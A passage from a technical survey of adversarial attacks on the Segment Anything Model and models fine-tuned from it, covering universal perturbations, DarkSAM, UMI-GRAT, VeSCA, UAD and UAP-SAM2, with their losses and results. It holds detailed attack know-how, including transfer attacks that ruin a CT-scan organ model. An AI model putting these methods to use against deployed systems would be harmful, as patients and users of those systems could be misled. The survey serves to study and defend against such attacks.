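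At 1/255 the universal pattern is almost harmless, but at 8/255 it is only four points behind the patterns made for individual images. An attacker who wants one pattern for every image therefore needs a larger budget, and the two attacks below both use 10/255. Later universal attacks target SAM 2 (Zhou and colleagues) and SAM 3 (Wang and colleagues; *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, 2026). An attack on a fine-tuned model can also start from a universal pattern.

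### Training a pattern that overrides the photograph

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SAM Meets UAP*, first tried the usual method, which they call image-centred. It pushes SAM's mask on the attacked image away from its mask on the clean one, as in *ATTACK-SAM*, but uses a different photograph at every step. They tested the resulting perturbation with random points on 100 unseen images from SA-1B. The mIoU with SAM's clean masks was 59.50%, compared with 86.97% for random noise of the same strength. When they used one photograph throughout, the mIoU for that photograph fell to 0.0%.

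They suspect that the method fails because its goal keeps changing. Each photograph has its own clean mask, so each step pulls the pattern in a direction that suits the current photograph and may undo earlier progress. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Croce and Hein's attack works even though it also changes images between steps and moves each image away from its own clean output. Their attack targets the features instead of the masks and combines ten images per step, and either difference could matter.

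Han and colleagues replaced the changing goal with a fixed one, using contrastive learning. This technique normally trains an encoder to give similar features to two versions of one image and different features to different images. Here SAM's encoder stays fixed and the pattern is what changes. The method needs features from three sources:

- The anchor $q$ comes from feeding the pattern to the encoder by itself, as if it were a picture.
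- The positive sample $k_+$ comes from an altered copy of the pattern. In the version that worked best, the alteration consists of adding a random photograph.
- The negative samples $k_-^i$ come from $K$ ordinary photographs. Since the encoder never changes, the attacker can compute these features once and store them.

The pattern then changes to reduce the InfoNCE loss, a standard choice in contrastive learning:

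$$L=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{(q\cdot k_-^i\,-\,q\cdot k_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

All the features have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity and can be at most 1. The loss falls as the pattern's features become more like those of the pattern plus a photograph, and less like those of ordinary photographs. A successful pattern gives nearly the same features whatever photograph it is added to. Zheng and colleagues rewarded a similar property, feature dominance, to help their targeted attack transfer. The loss contains no prompts or masks, so the pattern isn't specific to any prompt.

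This method reduced the mIoU to 15.01%. The choice of alteration for the positive sample made a very large difference:

| Alteration of the pattern | mIoU with the clean masks (%) |
|---|---|
| Cropping and resizing | 85.11 |
| Adding uniform noise | 81.14 |
| Cutting out a square | 75.48 |
| Shifting the colours | 61.64 |
| Adding a photograph | 15.01 |

Cropping produced a pattern hardly better than random noise. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker adds the finished pattern to a photograph without cropping or moving it, so training it to withstand cropping is of little use. They think colour shifts did better than noise because photographs, like colour shifts, consist mostly of smooth variation.

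Storing more photographs as negative samples strengthened the attack, lowering the mIoU from 38.91% with one to 19.88% with ten and 15.01% with 100. Even with one, the attack beat the image-centred attack by 20 points. The temperature $\tau$, 0.1 by default, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Much lower values ruined the attack, leaving the mIoU above 60%, while a value of 1 gave 13.48%, slightly better than the default. Giving the added photograph a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 also helped slightly, lowering the mIoU to 14.21%.

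Han and colleagues compared features from SAM's encoder to see why the pattern works. Two unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.55, but an attacked photograph and its original had only 0.40. Adding the pattern therefore changes the features more than replacing the photograph with an unrelated one. The pattern alone and the pattern plus a photograph had a similarity of 0.87, which is what the loss rewards. They conclude that the pattern works by adding strong features of its own rather than by exploiting weak spots in each photograph. They also suggest that training with negative samples makes the pattern cancel features that most photographs share, though they regard the evidence as partial.

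### Smaller masks from points and larger masks from boxes

With a point prompt, the same pattern made the mask shrink towards the point or disappear, but with a box prompt it made the mask grow beyond its original area and blurred its edges.

Han and colleagues say they have no clear explanation, but they suggest that the pattern may make SAM's scores more alike across the image, so that the decoder can no longer separate the object from its surroundings. With a point prompt, the area outside the mask is usually much larger than the area inside, so the mask would shrink. With a box prompt, SAM tends to predict an object that occupies much of the box, so the mask would spread. The only evidence for the box-prompt effect is a set of example pictures, since all their measurements use point prompts.

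The growth may also be specific to this pattern. Croce and Hein's attacks on single images left many masks from box prompts empty, and the attack described next mostly produced near-empty masks for both kinds of prompt.

### DarkSAM

*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) returns to attacking the masks. The attacker has the public SAM but doesn't know the user's images or prompts. DarkSAM's shadow target strategy picks ten random prompts for each training image and merges the masks that SAM returns for them. The merged mask, called the semantic blueprint, covers most of the things a user might ask SAM to segment. DarkSAM then treats the area inside it as object and the rest as background.

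The spatial part of the loss tries to swap the two:

$$J_{\text{sa}}=\operatorname{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta,P)\cdot m,\;-t\,m\big)+\operatorname{MSE}\big(f(x+\delta,P)\cdot(1-m),\;t\,(1-m)\big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of ten prompts, $m$ is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term moves the scores on objects towards $-t$, below SAM's threshold of zero, so that SAM leaves them out of the mask. The second moves the background's scores towards $+t$, so that SAM includes the background in the mask. The default $t$ is 1, and values up to 1,000 made little difference.

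The frequency part is meant to damage texture. A wavelet transform separates an image into coarse structure, $C(x)$, and fine detail, $D(x)$. DarkSAM penalises changes to the first and rewards changes to the second:

$$J_{\text{fa}}=\operatorname{MSE}\big(C(x),\,C(x+\delta)\big)-\mu\,\operatorname{MSE}\big(D(x),\,D(x+\delta)\big)$$

The attack minimises $J_{\text{sa}}+\lambda J_{\text{fa}}$, with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$.

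Zhou and colleagues made each pattern from 100 images and tested it on 2,000, using four datasets: ADE20K, COCO, Cityscapes (street scenes) and SA-1B. The table shows the mIoU, in per cent, between SAM's masks and the true masks for ViT-B at 10/255. In each cell, the first number is for a single-point prompt and the second is for a single-box prompt. Each pattern was tested with the same kind of prompt used to make it.

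| Images used to make the pattern | Tested on ADE20K | Tested on COCO | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.39 / 74.59 | 62.79 / 79.00 | 50.70 / 64.60 | 77.21 / 89.41 |
| ADE20K | 0.43 / 4.87 | 3.21 / 10.74 | 0.02 / 1.64 | 5.81 / 14.81 |
| COCO | 0.42 / 1.51 | 1.16 / 2.97 | 0.76 / 1.96 | 2.46 / 9.22 |
| Cityscapes | 10.54 / 17.39 | 22.23 / 26.43 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 22.11 / 16.10 |
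| SA-1B | 0.24 / 16.81 | 0.91 / 27.38 | 0.04 / 9.19 | 0.14 / 5.19 |

Most of the scores for point prompts in the table are close to zero, even when the pattern comes from a different dataset. Scores for box prompts are somewhat higher. On COCO with point prompts, a pattern made from SA-1B leaves an mIoU of 0.91% and one made from Cityscapes leaves 22.23%, which doesn't really support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the choice of training images has only a minor effect. In their appendix they suggest that street scenes are too narrow a sample, which seems right. SA-1B, which they single out as the best source, is best only for point prompts. For box prompts, COCO was better on three of the four test sets.

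HQ-SAM, a variant of SAM that aims at more precise masks, and PerSAM, a variant that adapts SAM to a particular object from one example, did about as badly as SAM. With point prompts, the mIoU averaged over all combinations of datasets was about 6% for HQ-SAM and 2% for PerSAM, compared with 4% for SAM. Each model was attacked with patterns made on that model. Patterns made on SAM also worked on the two variants, but all three use the ViT-B encoder, so this is little evidence of transfer to a model with a different encoder. For transfer between ViT-B and ViT-L, Zhou and colleagues show only example pictures, in which the attack succeeds in both directions.

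They report many of their other results as an "attack success rate", which here means the drop in mIoU, not the share of attacks that succeed. The rate therefore can't exceed the clean mIoU. On Cityscapes with point prompts, a pattern that erased every mask would score only 50.70%.

When the user gave a point, the patterns lowered mIoU less on ViT-L than on ViT-B. A pattern made from SA-1B and tested on SA-1B lowered it by 48.03 points on ViT-L and 77.07 on ViT-B. Results for boxes were mixed. A pattern made from SA-1B and tested on COCO lowered mIoU by 66.68 points on ViT-L and 51.62 on ViT-B.

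DarkSAM also depends on the prompt more than its results with matching prompts suggest. Patterns made with box prompts worked well against point prompts, but patterns made with point prompts lowered the box score on COCO by only 22.30 percentage points on average, from 79% to about 57%. Building the merged mask from five points and five boxes largely removed this weakness, lowering the box score on COCO by 71.87 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues varied the number of point prompts from one to 100, the attack was strongest at ten, perhaps because the merged masks of many random points contain a lot of redundant material.

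In the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, giving SAM several points on the same object improved the masks on clean images but not on attacked ones. DarkSAM also remained effective in a brief test of changes to contrast and brightness. At a smaller budget of 6/255, it still lowered the mIoU on ADE20K by more than 45 points.

Zhou and colleagues compared DarkSAM with five older attacks, which they adapted to produce universal patterns. None of the five lowered the mIoU by more than 13.20 points, while DarkSAM lowered it by at least 50.63. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that the usual method works badly. But Zhou and colleagues left out the two universal attacks already designed for SAM, one by Han and colleagues and the other by Croce and Hein. On SA-1B with point prompts, DarkSAM left an mIoU of 0.14% and Han and colleagues' pattern left 15.01%, both at 10/255. DarkSAM's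 score was measured against the true masks and the other against SAM's masks for the clean images, but an empty mask scores zero either way, so DarkSAM probably erased more. However, Han and colleagues don't name the encoder size they attacked, and a larger encoder could account for some of the difference.

### Whether SAM relies on texture

DarkSAM's frequency loss rests on an earlier claim by Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Segment Anything Model*, that SAM depends more on texture than on shape to recognise objects. To test this, they made images in which the two cues disagree. They might fill the silhouette of a bear with stripes and the background with a checkerboard, so that the bear differs from its surroundings in texture but has no clear colour contrast along its edge. They then drew the outline of a cat over the picture. In most of their examples, SAM's mask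 followed the textured region instead of the outline, though the outline still had some influence. In one picture, a person easily sees a bird, but SAM returned the mask of an airplane defined only by its texture.

If SAM finds objects by their texture, a pattern that scrambles fine detail should make them hard to find. Reliance on texture would also help explain why SAM segments foggy or blurred images much better than images with faint adversarial patterns. DarkSAM's results fit this idea. Zhou and colleagues report that adding the frequency loss to the spatial loss improved transfer between datasets, and that removing any part of the full loss weakened the attack.

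The frequency loss is a poor test of the idea, however, because it doesn't involve SAM at all. The wavelet transform is linear, so $C(x+\delta)-C(x)=C(\delta)$, and the same holds for $D$. Apart from the clipping of pixel values, the photograph cancels out:

$$J_{\text{fa}}=\operatorname{MSE}\big(C(\delta),\,0\big)-\mu\,\operatorname{MSE}\big(D(\delta),\,0\big)$$

The loss favours a fine-grained pattern over a smooth one, but the reward for fine detail is tiny. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the squared change in a pixel is at most (10/255)², or about 0.0015, and the two weights reduce this to about 0.0000015. By comparison, the spatial loss is 1 when every score misses its target by 1. If the code follows the published formula, the benefit probably comes from the penalty on smooth patterns, which has 100 times the weight. Fine patterns may work well for reasons unrelated to texture,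 and Han and colleagues' account of a pattern that overrides the photograph doesn't depend on texture.

The experiment with conflicting cues is limited to a few example images without scores. The striped bear also has a shape, formed by the border where the stripes meet the checkerboard. SAM therefore segmented a region that differs from its surroundings rather than one enclosed by a line, which doesn't mean that it ignores shape. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024) gives the claim some separate support, concluding that SAM relies mainly on texture and sometimes even treats a complicated shape as a texture.

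Cohen, Meivar and colleagues (2025), in *TextureSAM*, reached the opposite conclusion about SAM 2. On images where the correct segments are areas of uniform texture, SAM 2 tended to break each area into many small pieces, which they attribute to a bias towards shape. They fine-tuned a small version of SAM 2 on ADE20K images after replacing the objects' textures with unrelated ones. This raised the mIoU by up to 0.20 on 256 natural images and by up to 0.18 on synthetic ones. In a later version of the work, *Decoupling Shape and Texture in SAM-2 via Controlled Texture Replacement* (2026), they report that the fine-tuned model's mIoU was nearly double SAM 2's on some aerial, satellite and metallographic images.

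The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A model that reacts strongly to small local changes could both follow a border between stripes and checks and cut a patterned surface into its separate elements. The models also differ, since SAM 2 has a different encoder and training data. The attacks show only that SAM's masks are very sensitive to faint, fine-grained changes. To find out whether texture is the reason, researchers could compare coarse and fine patterns with the same perturbation budget and spatial loss, and check whether the fine ones do most damage to objects that SAM can distinguish only by their texture.

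## Attacks that transfer from the public model to models built on it

A hospital that fine-tunes SAM on its own CT scans can keep both the scans and the fine-tuned model private, but anyone can download the original SAM. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public weights are enough to attack such a model. They say they are the first to attack SAM's downstream models this way.

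The usual black-box attacks are hard to carry out here. An attacker who submits altered images and watches the results may need thousands of attempts, which takes time and attracts attention. An attacker who trains a substitute for the private model needs data much like the hospital's. Xia and colleagues assume only the public SAM and the image under attack. The attacker looks for a perturbation that solves

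$$\max_{\delta}\; L_\tau\big(f_\tau(x+\delta),\,f_\tau(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $f_\tau$ is the private model and $L_\tau$ measures the damage to its output. The attacker can't compute either one, so has to maximise a quantity computed from the public SAM that is likely to raise $L_\tau$ as well.

The image features are the obvious target, because developers who adapt SAM usually keep its image encoder, adjust it slightly and train a new decoder from scratch. Two common ways of adjusting the encoder leave its original weights frozen. LoRA adds small trainable corrections to some of those weights, and adapters are small trainable layers placed between the frozen ones. The private model therefore keeps most of the public encoder, so a perturbation that distorts the public model's features will probably distort the private model's too.

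Models built on SAM don't keep its original decoder, so attacks on SAM's masks transfer badly to them. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the *ATTACK-SAM* method on a shadow-detection model built on SAM. This raised the model's error rate only from 1.01% to 1.43%, while a simple attack on the features raised it to 3.01%.

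### How fine-tuning changes the gradient

Even a light adjustment of the encoder makes the attack less accurate. Xia and colleagues treat the encoder as a chain of $m$ layers and write each fine-tuned layer as the original layer $f_i$ plus a correction $h_i$. The gradient that guides an attack is a product of the derivatives of all the layers, so the gradients of the private and public models differ by

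$$g_\tau-g_s=\nabla L\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i\big)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\Big)$$

For two layers, the bracket is $\nabla f_1\nabla h_2+\nabla h_1\nabla f_2+\nabla h_1\nabla h_2$. Each correction is multiplied by the derivatives of the other layers, so small corrections throughout a deep encoder can add up to a large change in the gradient's direction. If the gradient for a pixel changes sign, an attack computed on the public SAM moves that pixel the wrong way.

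The formula shows that the gradients differ, but not by how much. It is also a simplification, because it evaluates both products at the private model's intermediate features, while the attacker can compute only SAM's. Xia and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the effect of attacking SAM with MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum. The attack changed SAM's features a lot, but had much less effect on the features of a medical model and a shadow model. It changed the features of a model for camouflaged objects almost as much as SAM's. The medical model's CT scans look quite unlike SAM's training images, whereas pictures of camouflaged animals are ordinary photographs.

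### UMI-GRAT

Xia and colleagues call their attack UMI-GRAT. It combines a new loss with a starting pattern that the attacker prepares in advance.

The attacker doesn't know the corrections $h_i$, so the loss simulates them with random noise:

$$L_{\text{GR}}=\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}r_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

$\Delta_i$ is the change that the perturbation causes in the output of layer $i$, $\Delta_m$ is the change in the final features, and $r_i$ is random noise. The sum adds randomly weighted changes in the earlier layers to the usual attack, which pushes the features away from their clean values. The attack should then depend less on exactly how the later layers of the public SAM process the image, which fine-tuning alters.

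Xia and colleagues derive this loss only loosely from the gradient formula. In the noise terms, they keep only the derivatives of the layers before layer $i$, whereas a strict expansion would keep all the derivatives, so the loss is best judged by its results.

The starting pattern, called the universal meta-initialisation, is a universal perturbation with an extra requirement: it should also be a place from which a few more steps produce a strong attack on any particular image. In each round, the attacker takes one ordinary photograph and computes two revised patterns. One is the result of five normal attack steps. The other is the smallest revision that makes the pattern succeed on this photograph. The pattern then moves towards both:

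$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\frac{\eta}{2}\Big((\delta_1-\delta)+(\delta_2-\delta)\Big)$$

Xia and colleagues set $\eta=1$, so the new pattern is the average of $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. They made seven passes through 20,000 images, half from SA-1B and half from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once.

To attack a CT scan, UMI-GRAT adds the pattern and takes one FGSM step that brings the scan's average features closer to those of ordinary photographs. It then takes ten steps with the new loss. These steps take 0.36 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.32 seconds for MI-FGSM.

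### Results on medical, shadow and camouflage models

Xia and colleagues used published models as stand-ins for private ones. The medical model, which outlines organs in abdominal CT scans, is a LoRA version of ViT-B. The shadow and camouflage models are adapter versions of ViT-H. All three have new decoders.

The table compares UMI-GRAT with five established transfer attacks, all run for ten steps with a budget of 10/255. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true masks, in per cent. The shadow error is the mean of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so labelling the whole image as shadow would give 50%. The camouflage score, reported on three datasets, is the structural similarity between the predicted and true masks, with a maximum of 1. A successful attack lowers Dice and structural similarity and raises the shadow error.

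| Attack | CT scans, Dice (%) | Shadow error (%) | COD10K, similarity | CAMO, similarity | CHAMELEON, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.340 |
| BSR | 25.70 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
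| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 15.56 | 0.349 | 0.321 | 0.315 |

The medical result is the most alarming. Even MI-FGSM halves the overlap, and UMI-GRAT leaves almost none. The gap between UMI-GRAT and the older attacks is too large to be chance. In five repeated runs on a subset of the data, UMI-GRAT left a Dice score of about 2%, while the best older attack left 27%.

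The shadow model resisted the attacks much better. UMI-GRAT did more than twice as much damage as any older attack, but the model still labelled most pixels correctly, with an error of 12.46%. Only UMI-GRAT combined with PGN came close to breaking the model, raising its error to 33.98%.

UMI-GRAT has no clear advantage on camouflaged objects, because all the attacks already transfer well. Xia and colleagues say that it performs best on COD10K and CHAMELEON, but on CHAMELEON it does so only on their other measure, the mean absolute error. ILPD reduces the similarity more on that dataset.

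Separate tests of the two components show that the loss accounts for most of the attack's effect on CT scans. Adding the loss to MI-FGSM reduced the Dice score from 40.83% to 6.34%, while adding only the starting pattern reduced it to 37.54%. The pattern may have helped so little partly because Xia and colleagues computed it on ViT-H, while the medical model uses ViT-B. It was more useful on shadows, where combining it with the loss raised the error from 8.07% to 12.46%. An attacker interested only in CT scans would therefore lose little by leaving out the pattern and the 20,000 images it requires.

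### VeSCA

An ordinary attack produces a single altered image that fools SAM. Fine-tuning shifts the set of images that fool the model, so this image may fall just outside it. VeSCA, a method by Qin and colleagues, instead searches for a whole region of images that fool SAM, because a large region is more likely to overlap with the set that fools the private, fine-tuned model.

VeSCA builds the region out of simplices, which together form a simplicial complex. A simplex is the simplest solid shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Each corner is an altered version of the same photograph, and every point inside the shape is a weighted average of the corners. If four corners change a pixel by +10, +10, −10 and +2, an equal mixture of them changes it by +3. An average can't exceed the largest change at the corners, so every image in the shape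 stays within the budget.

For each simplex $S$, VeSCA solves

$$\max_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\in S}\Big[L\big(\phi(x'),\,\phi(x)\big)\Big]+\lambda\log V(S)$$

The first term is the average distance between the features of images in the shape and those of the clean image. $V(S)$ is the volume of the shape. Without the volume term, the corners could all converge on one effective adversarial image, and the shape would be no better than an ordinary attack. VeSCA adds the corners one at a time, placing each new corner at the centre of the existing ones before optimising it. The default is a complex of four tetrahedra, from which the attacker then picks a random image to use.

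For the first corner only, VeSCA also pulls the features towards the average features of 40 images from SA-1B while pushing them away from those of the clean image. Qin and colleagues call this domain re-adaptation. Like UMI-GRAT's single step towards the features of ordinary photographs, it is meant to bring an unusual image closer to the kind SAM was trained on.

Qin and colleagues tested their attack on five datasets, again at 10/255. Besides the shadow and camouflage models, they attacked SAM-Road, which maps roads in satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which pairs SAM with a detector that finds objects described in text. The table omits their second error measure for camouflage.

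| Model and measure | No attack | Best older attack | VeSCA | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, error (%) | 1.01 | 11.96 (UMI-GRAT) | 13.23 | 10.60% |
| Camouflage on CAMO, similarity | 0.847 | 0.331 (MANDA) | 0.316 | 4.53% |
| Camouflage on CHAMELEON, similarity | 0.896 | 0.322 (UMI-GRAT) | 0.317 | 1.55% |
| SAM-Road, recall (%) | 67.91 | 22.96 (UMI-GRAT) | 20.05 | 12.71% |
| Grounded SAM, average precision (%) | 51.26 | 32.26 (MANDA) | 28.93 | 10.32% |

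The 12.7% improvement that Qin and colleagues report in their abstract for VeSCA, across three categories of model and five datasets, is the largest single gain, on SAM-Road, rather than an average. SAM-Road still found 22.96% of the roads under UMI-GRAT and 20.05% under VeSCA, a difference of 2.9 percentage points, or 12.7% of UMI-GRAT's score. VeSCA's reduction in recall was about 6% larger than UMI-GRAT's. The mean of all seven reported gains is also about 6%, and the smallest is 1.23%.

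VeSCA also takes more computation for each image. It optimises more than a dozen corners for ten steps each, while UMI-GRAT takes ten steps in total once its starting pattern is ready. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps. The study includes no medical model, so it doesn't show whether VeSCA would beat UMI-GRAT on CT scans, where UMI-GRAT was most successful.

In tests of VeSCA's components on the shadow model, the 40 reference images contributed more to its success than the simplicial complex did. Without the images, the best version of the complex reached an error of only 6.26%, about half of UMI-GRAT's. Adding them raised the error to 11.52%, and randomly rotating small image patches raised it to 13.23%. When Qin and colleagues started from UMI-GRAT's universal pattern instead of the 40 images, the error was 10.76%. The 40 images, a sample of SAM's training data, therefore did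 slightly better than a pattern that needed 20,000 images.

### Attacks as a way to protect images

*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* uses transfer attacks to protect images. With SAM, anyone can cut a figure out of an artwork or a personal photograph with one click and reuse it. The paper proposes that people add a perturbation to their pictures before posting them, which would give the images "the right to be unsegmented." People can't know which model or prompt someone will later use, so the perturbation has to work across many models and prompts.

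To make the distorted copy $\hat{x}$ that serves as its target, the method, UAD, assigns every pixel a small movement and adjusts these movements to minimise

$$\operatorname{SSIM}(\hat{x},\,x)+\lambda_C L_C+\lambda_F L_F$$

SSIM measures how similar the two images are in structure, so minimising it changes the shapes in the picture. The term $L_C$ penalises uneven movement, which keeps local textures and parts of objects recognisable. $L_F$ measures how far the features of the distorted copy are from those that a small perturbation can reach. To estimate this, UAD runs a four-step trial attack each time it updates the distortion. It also mixes patches from several distortions, because a single one didn't change the structure enough.

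UAD then fixes the distorted copy and searches for the actual perturbation:

$$\min_{\delta}\; d(\hat{x},\,x+\delta)-d(x,\,x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the features. The perturbed picture still looks like the original to a person, but its features resemble those of the distorted copy, and the masks tend to follow the distorted shapes.

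The researchers computed perturbations on ViT-B at 8/255 for 1,000 SA-1B images with almost 99,000 masks, and tested them with point and box prompts. FastSAM is a faster model with a different architecture, trained on 2% of SAM's data. The table shows the mIoU with the annotated masks in per cent. Lower values mean better protection.

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
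| *ATTACK-SAM* on many points | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
| TAP, which pushes features away | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 37.67 |
| PATA++, which copies another image's features | 61.54 | 71.02 | 73.16 | 32.85 |
| UAD | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |

UAD was the best of these methods on every model, but it gives weak protection. On ViT-H, only 23.42% of the masks had an IoU below 50%, so someone cutting out an object would usually still get a usable outline. The low scores on FastSAM are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include unattacked images. Even the weakest attack appears to ruin most of FastSAM's masks, but some of those masks may have been poor before the attack.

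The ranking supports the paper's claim that attacks with a target transfer better. The suggested reason is that a different model may treat features pushed in an arbitrary direction as noise, but will recognise features that belong to real shapes. VeSCA's success with 40 reference images fits this explanation. But UMI-GRAT transferred very well to the medical model, even though its main loss only pushes features away. The older attacks that only push features away may have done badly here because they were weak in general. TAP left an mIoU of 63.49% even on the model it attacked directly. Croce and Hein's attack, which also only pushes features away, did far more damage at the same budget, though that test used single points and other images.

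### SAM-Med3D

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) found that medical models are not always as easy to attack by transfer as the results on CT scans might suggest. They trained six models of different designs from scratch on CT, PET and MRI scans, and attacked each one with perturbations made on the others. They also used these perturbations against SAM-Med3D, a model for three-dimensional scans that its developers trained on large medical datasets.

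Attacks on pixel values did not transfer to SAM-Med3D and hardly transferred between the six smaller models. On a set of abdominal CT scans, PGD at 8/255 lowered the Dice score by 43.66 points on the model it was computed on, but by only 1.3 points on average on the other five, little more than random noise did. FGSM transferred somewhat better, which suggests that PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to one model.

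VAFA, an attack that alters the frequencies of a scan, was more effective. When made on the same model, it lowered the scores of the other five by 43.42 points on average. It also transferred better to SAM-Med3D, though it did less damage there than on models trained on a single dataset. Malik and colleagues separated VAFA's perturbations by frequency and found that the coarse patterns caused most of the damage. They suggest that such patterns affect general structures that many models rely on.

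VAFA isn't always better. On scans of head and neck tumours, it transferred poorly and FGSM did more damage. The attacks' budgets are hard to compare because VAFA limits how much it changes frequencies rather than pixel values. But on most of the datasets, VAFA's altered scans were closer to the originals by a measure of perceived similarity, so its advantage probably doesn't come from making more visible changes.

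Malik and colleagues attribute SAM-Med3D's resistance to its large training set. Another explanation is that it had less in common with the attacked models. The six smaller models were trained on the same data, but SAM-Med3D was not. More importantly, SAM-Med3D was not built from any of them. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the results of Xia and colleagues, whose attacker had the encoder that the medical model started from, but it does show that the attack is much harder without that encoder.

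### When transfer works

Attacks transfer more easily between models with a common origin, but the models don't have to share weights. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H have separate weights but the same training data and closely related designs. Xia and colleagues used UMI-GRAT to attack ViT-B on 500 SA-1B images and tested SAM's automatic mode. The mIoU was 2.21% on ViT-B, 9.27% on ViT-L and 15.41% on ViT-H. Attacks made on ViT-H transferred less well, and UMI-GRAT did slightly worse than MI-FGSM when the attack was made on ViT-L. An attacker who doesn't know which size a company fine-tuned could start with ViT-B, or attack two sizes at once, which improved UAD's transfer.

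Attacks transfer less reliably as the models' training and purpose diverge. UAD failed against SEEM, although Croce and Hein had easily damaged SEEM by attacking its own encoder. SEEM learned from images with category labels, and the UAD paper suggests that this organises its features differently from SAM's. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also attributes poor transfer between conventional segmentation models partly to differences in their features. Models within the SAM family differ less. Shen and colleagues found that T-RA, made on ViT-B, was particularly damaging to the ViT-B version of HQ-SAM, and Wang and colleagues carried a pattern over from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 without changing it.

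Retraining more of the encoder seems to protect a model less than one might expect. In tests by Qin and colleagues, VeSCA lowered the scores of models with the original encoder, with adapters and with every encoder weight fine-tuned. Grounded SAM, which uses SAM's encoder as released, lost a smaller share of its score than SAM-Road did. The attack didn't target Grounded SAM's separate detector, which could still locate objects for SAM to segment.

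Keeping its data and fine-tuned weights secret therefore gives a company little protection if an attacker knows or guesses that the model was built on SAM. Controlling who can alter the model's input images may be more effective. UMI-GRAT and VeSCA both compute a perturbation for a particular image, and the attacker has to replace the clean image with the altered one before the model processes it. That is easy for someone who uploads a photograph to a website, but for a CT scan it requires access to the hospital's systems between the scanner and the model.

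## Attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3

Attacks designed for SAM lost most of their effect when researchers first ran them on SAM 2. Zhou and colleagues tested plain PGD, *ATTACK-SAM*, S-RA, UAD and DarkSAM on two video datasets, YouTube-VOS and MOSE, with a budget of 10/255. DarkSAM, a universal attack, lowered SAM's score by 98.25% of its original value but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. Attacks designed for SAM 2 and SAM 3 have since closed most of this gap.

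### Why the older attacks were weaker on SAM 2

Zhou and colleagues propose two causes. The first is guidance from the user's prompt, which SAM 2 stores from the first frame and reuses for all later ones. To test this, they computed a DarkSAM pattern on the first frame and added it to every later frame. The pattern did little damage, even at a perturbation budget of 32/255. The second cause is the link between frames. SAM 2 still segmented a frame in the middle of a video well when they added noise to that frame alone, but the current frame's mask became noticeably worse when they disturbed the features of the preceding frames, which SAM 2 keeps in its memory.

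The evidence from these tests consists of example pictures. Still-image results in the same paper suggest that video isn't the main reason DarkSAM fails. SAM 2's memory is empty on a still image, yet DarkSAM left an mIoU of 53% to 64% on still frames, close to the 52% to 68% it left on video. Poor transfer between models doesn't explain these scores either, because Zhou and colleagues computed the patterns on the smallest SAM 2 itself. They also mention SAM 2's newer design and more varied training data, which seem a likelier explanation.

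### UAP-SAM2

Zhou and colleagues then designed UAP-SAM2, which makes one pattern for every video, frame and prompt. It divides each training frame into equal regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular click. They tried between 8 and 512 regions, and 256 worked best. The attack minimises the sum of three losses:

$$J=J_{\text{sa}}+J_{\text{fa}}+J_{\text{ma}}$$

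The semantic confusion loss, $J_{\text{sa}}$, acts on the masks. It pushes the scores of object pixels towards the background, much as DarkSAM does.

The feature shift loss acts on the image encoder $\phi$. Write $\tilde{x}_i$ for frame $i$ with the pattern added, and $e_i$ for the average features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame:

$$J_{\text{fa}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde{x}_i),\,e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\cos(\phi(\tilde{x}_i),\,\phi(x_k))/\tau}}$$

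The frames $x_k$ come from other videos. The loss falls as the attacked frame's features become less like those of its clean version and more like those of unrelated scenes.

The memory misalignment loss makes neighbouring attacked frames less alike:

$$J_{\text{ma}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(\phi(\tilde{x}_{i+1}),\,\phi(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

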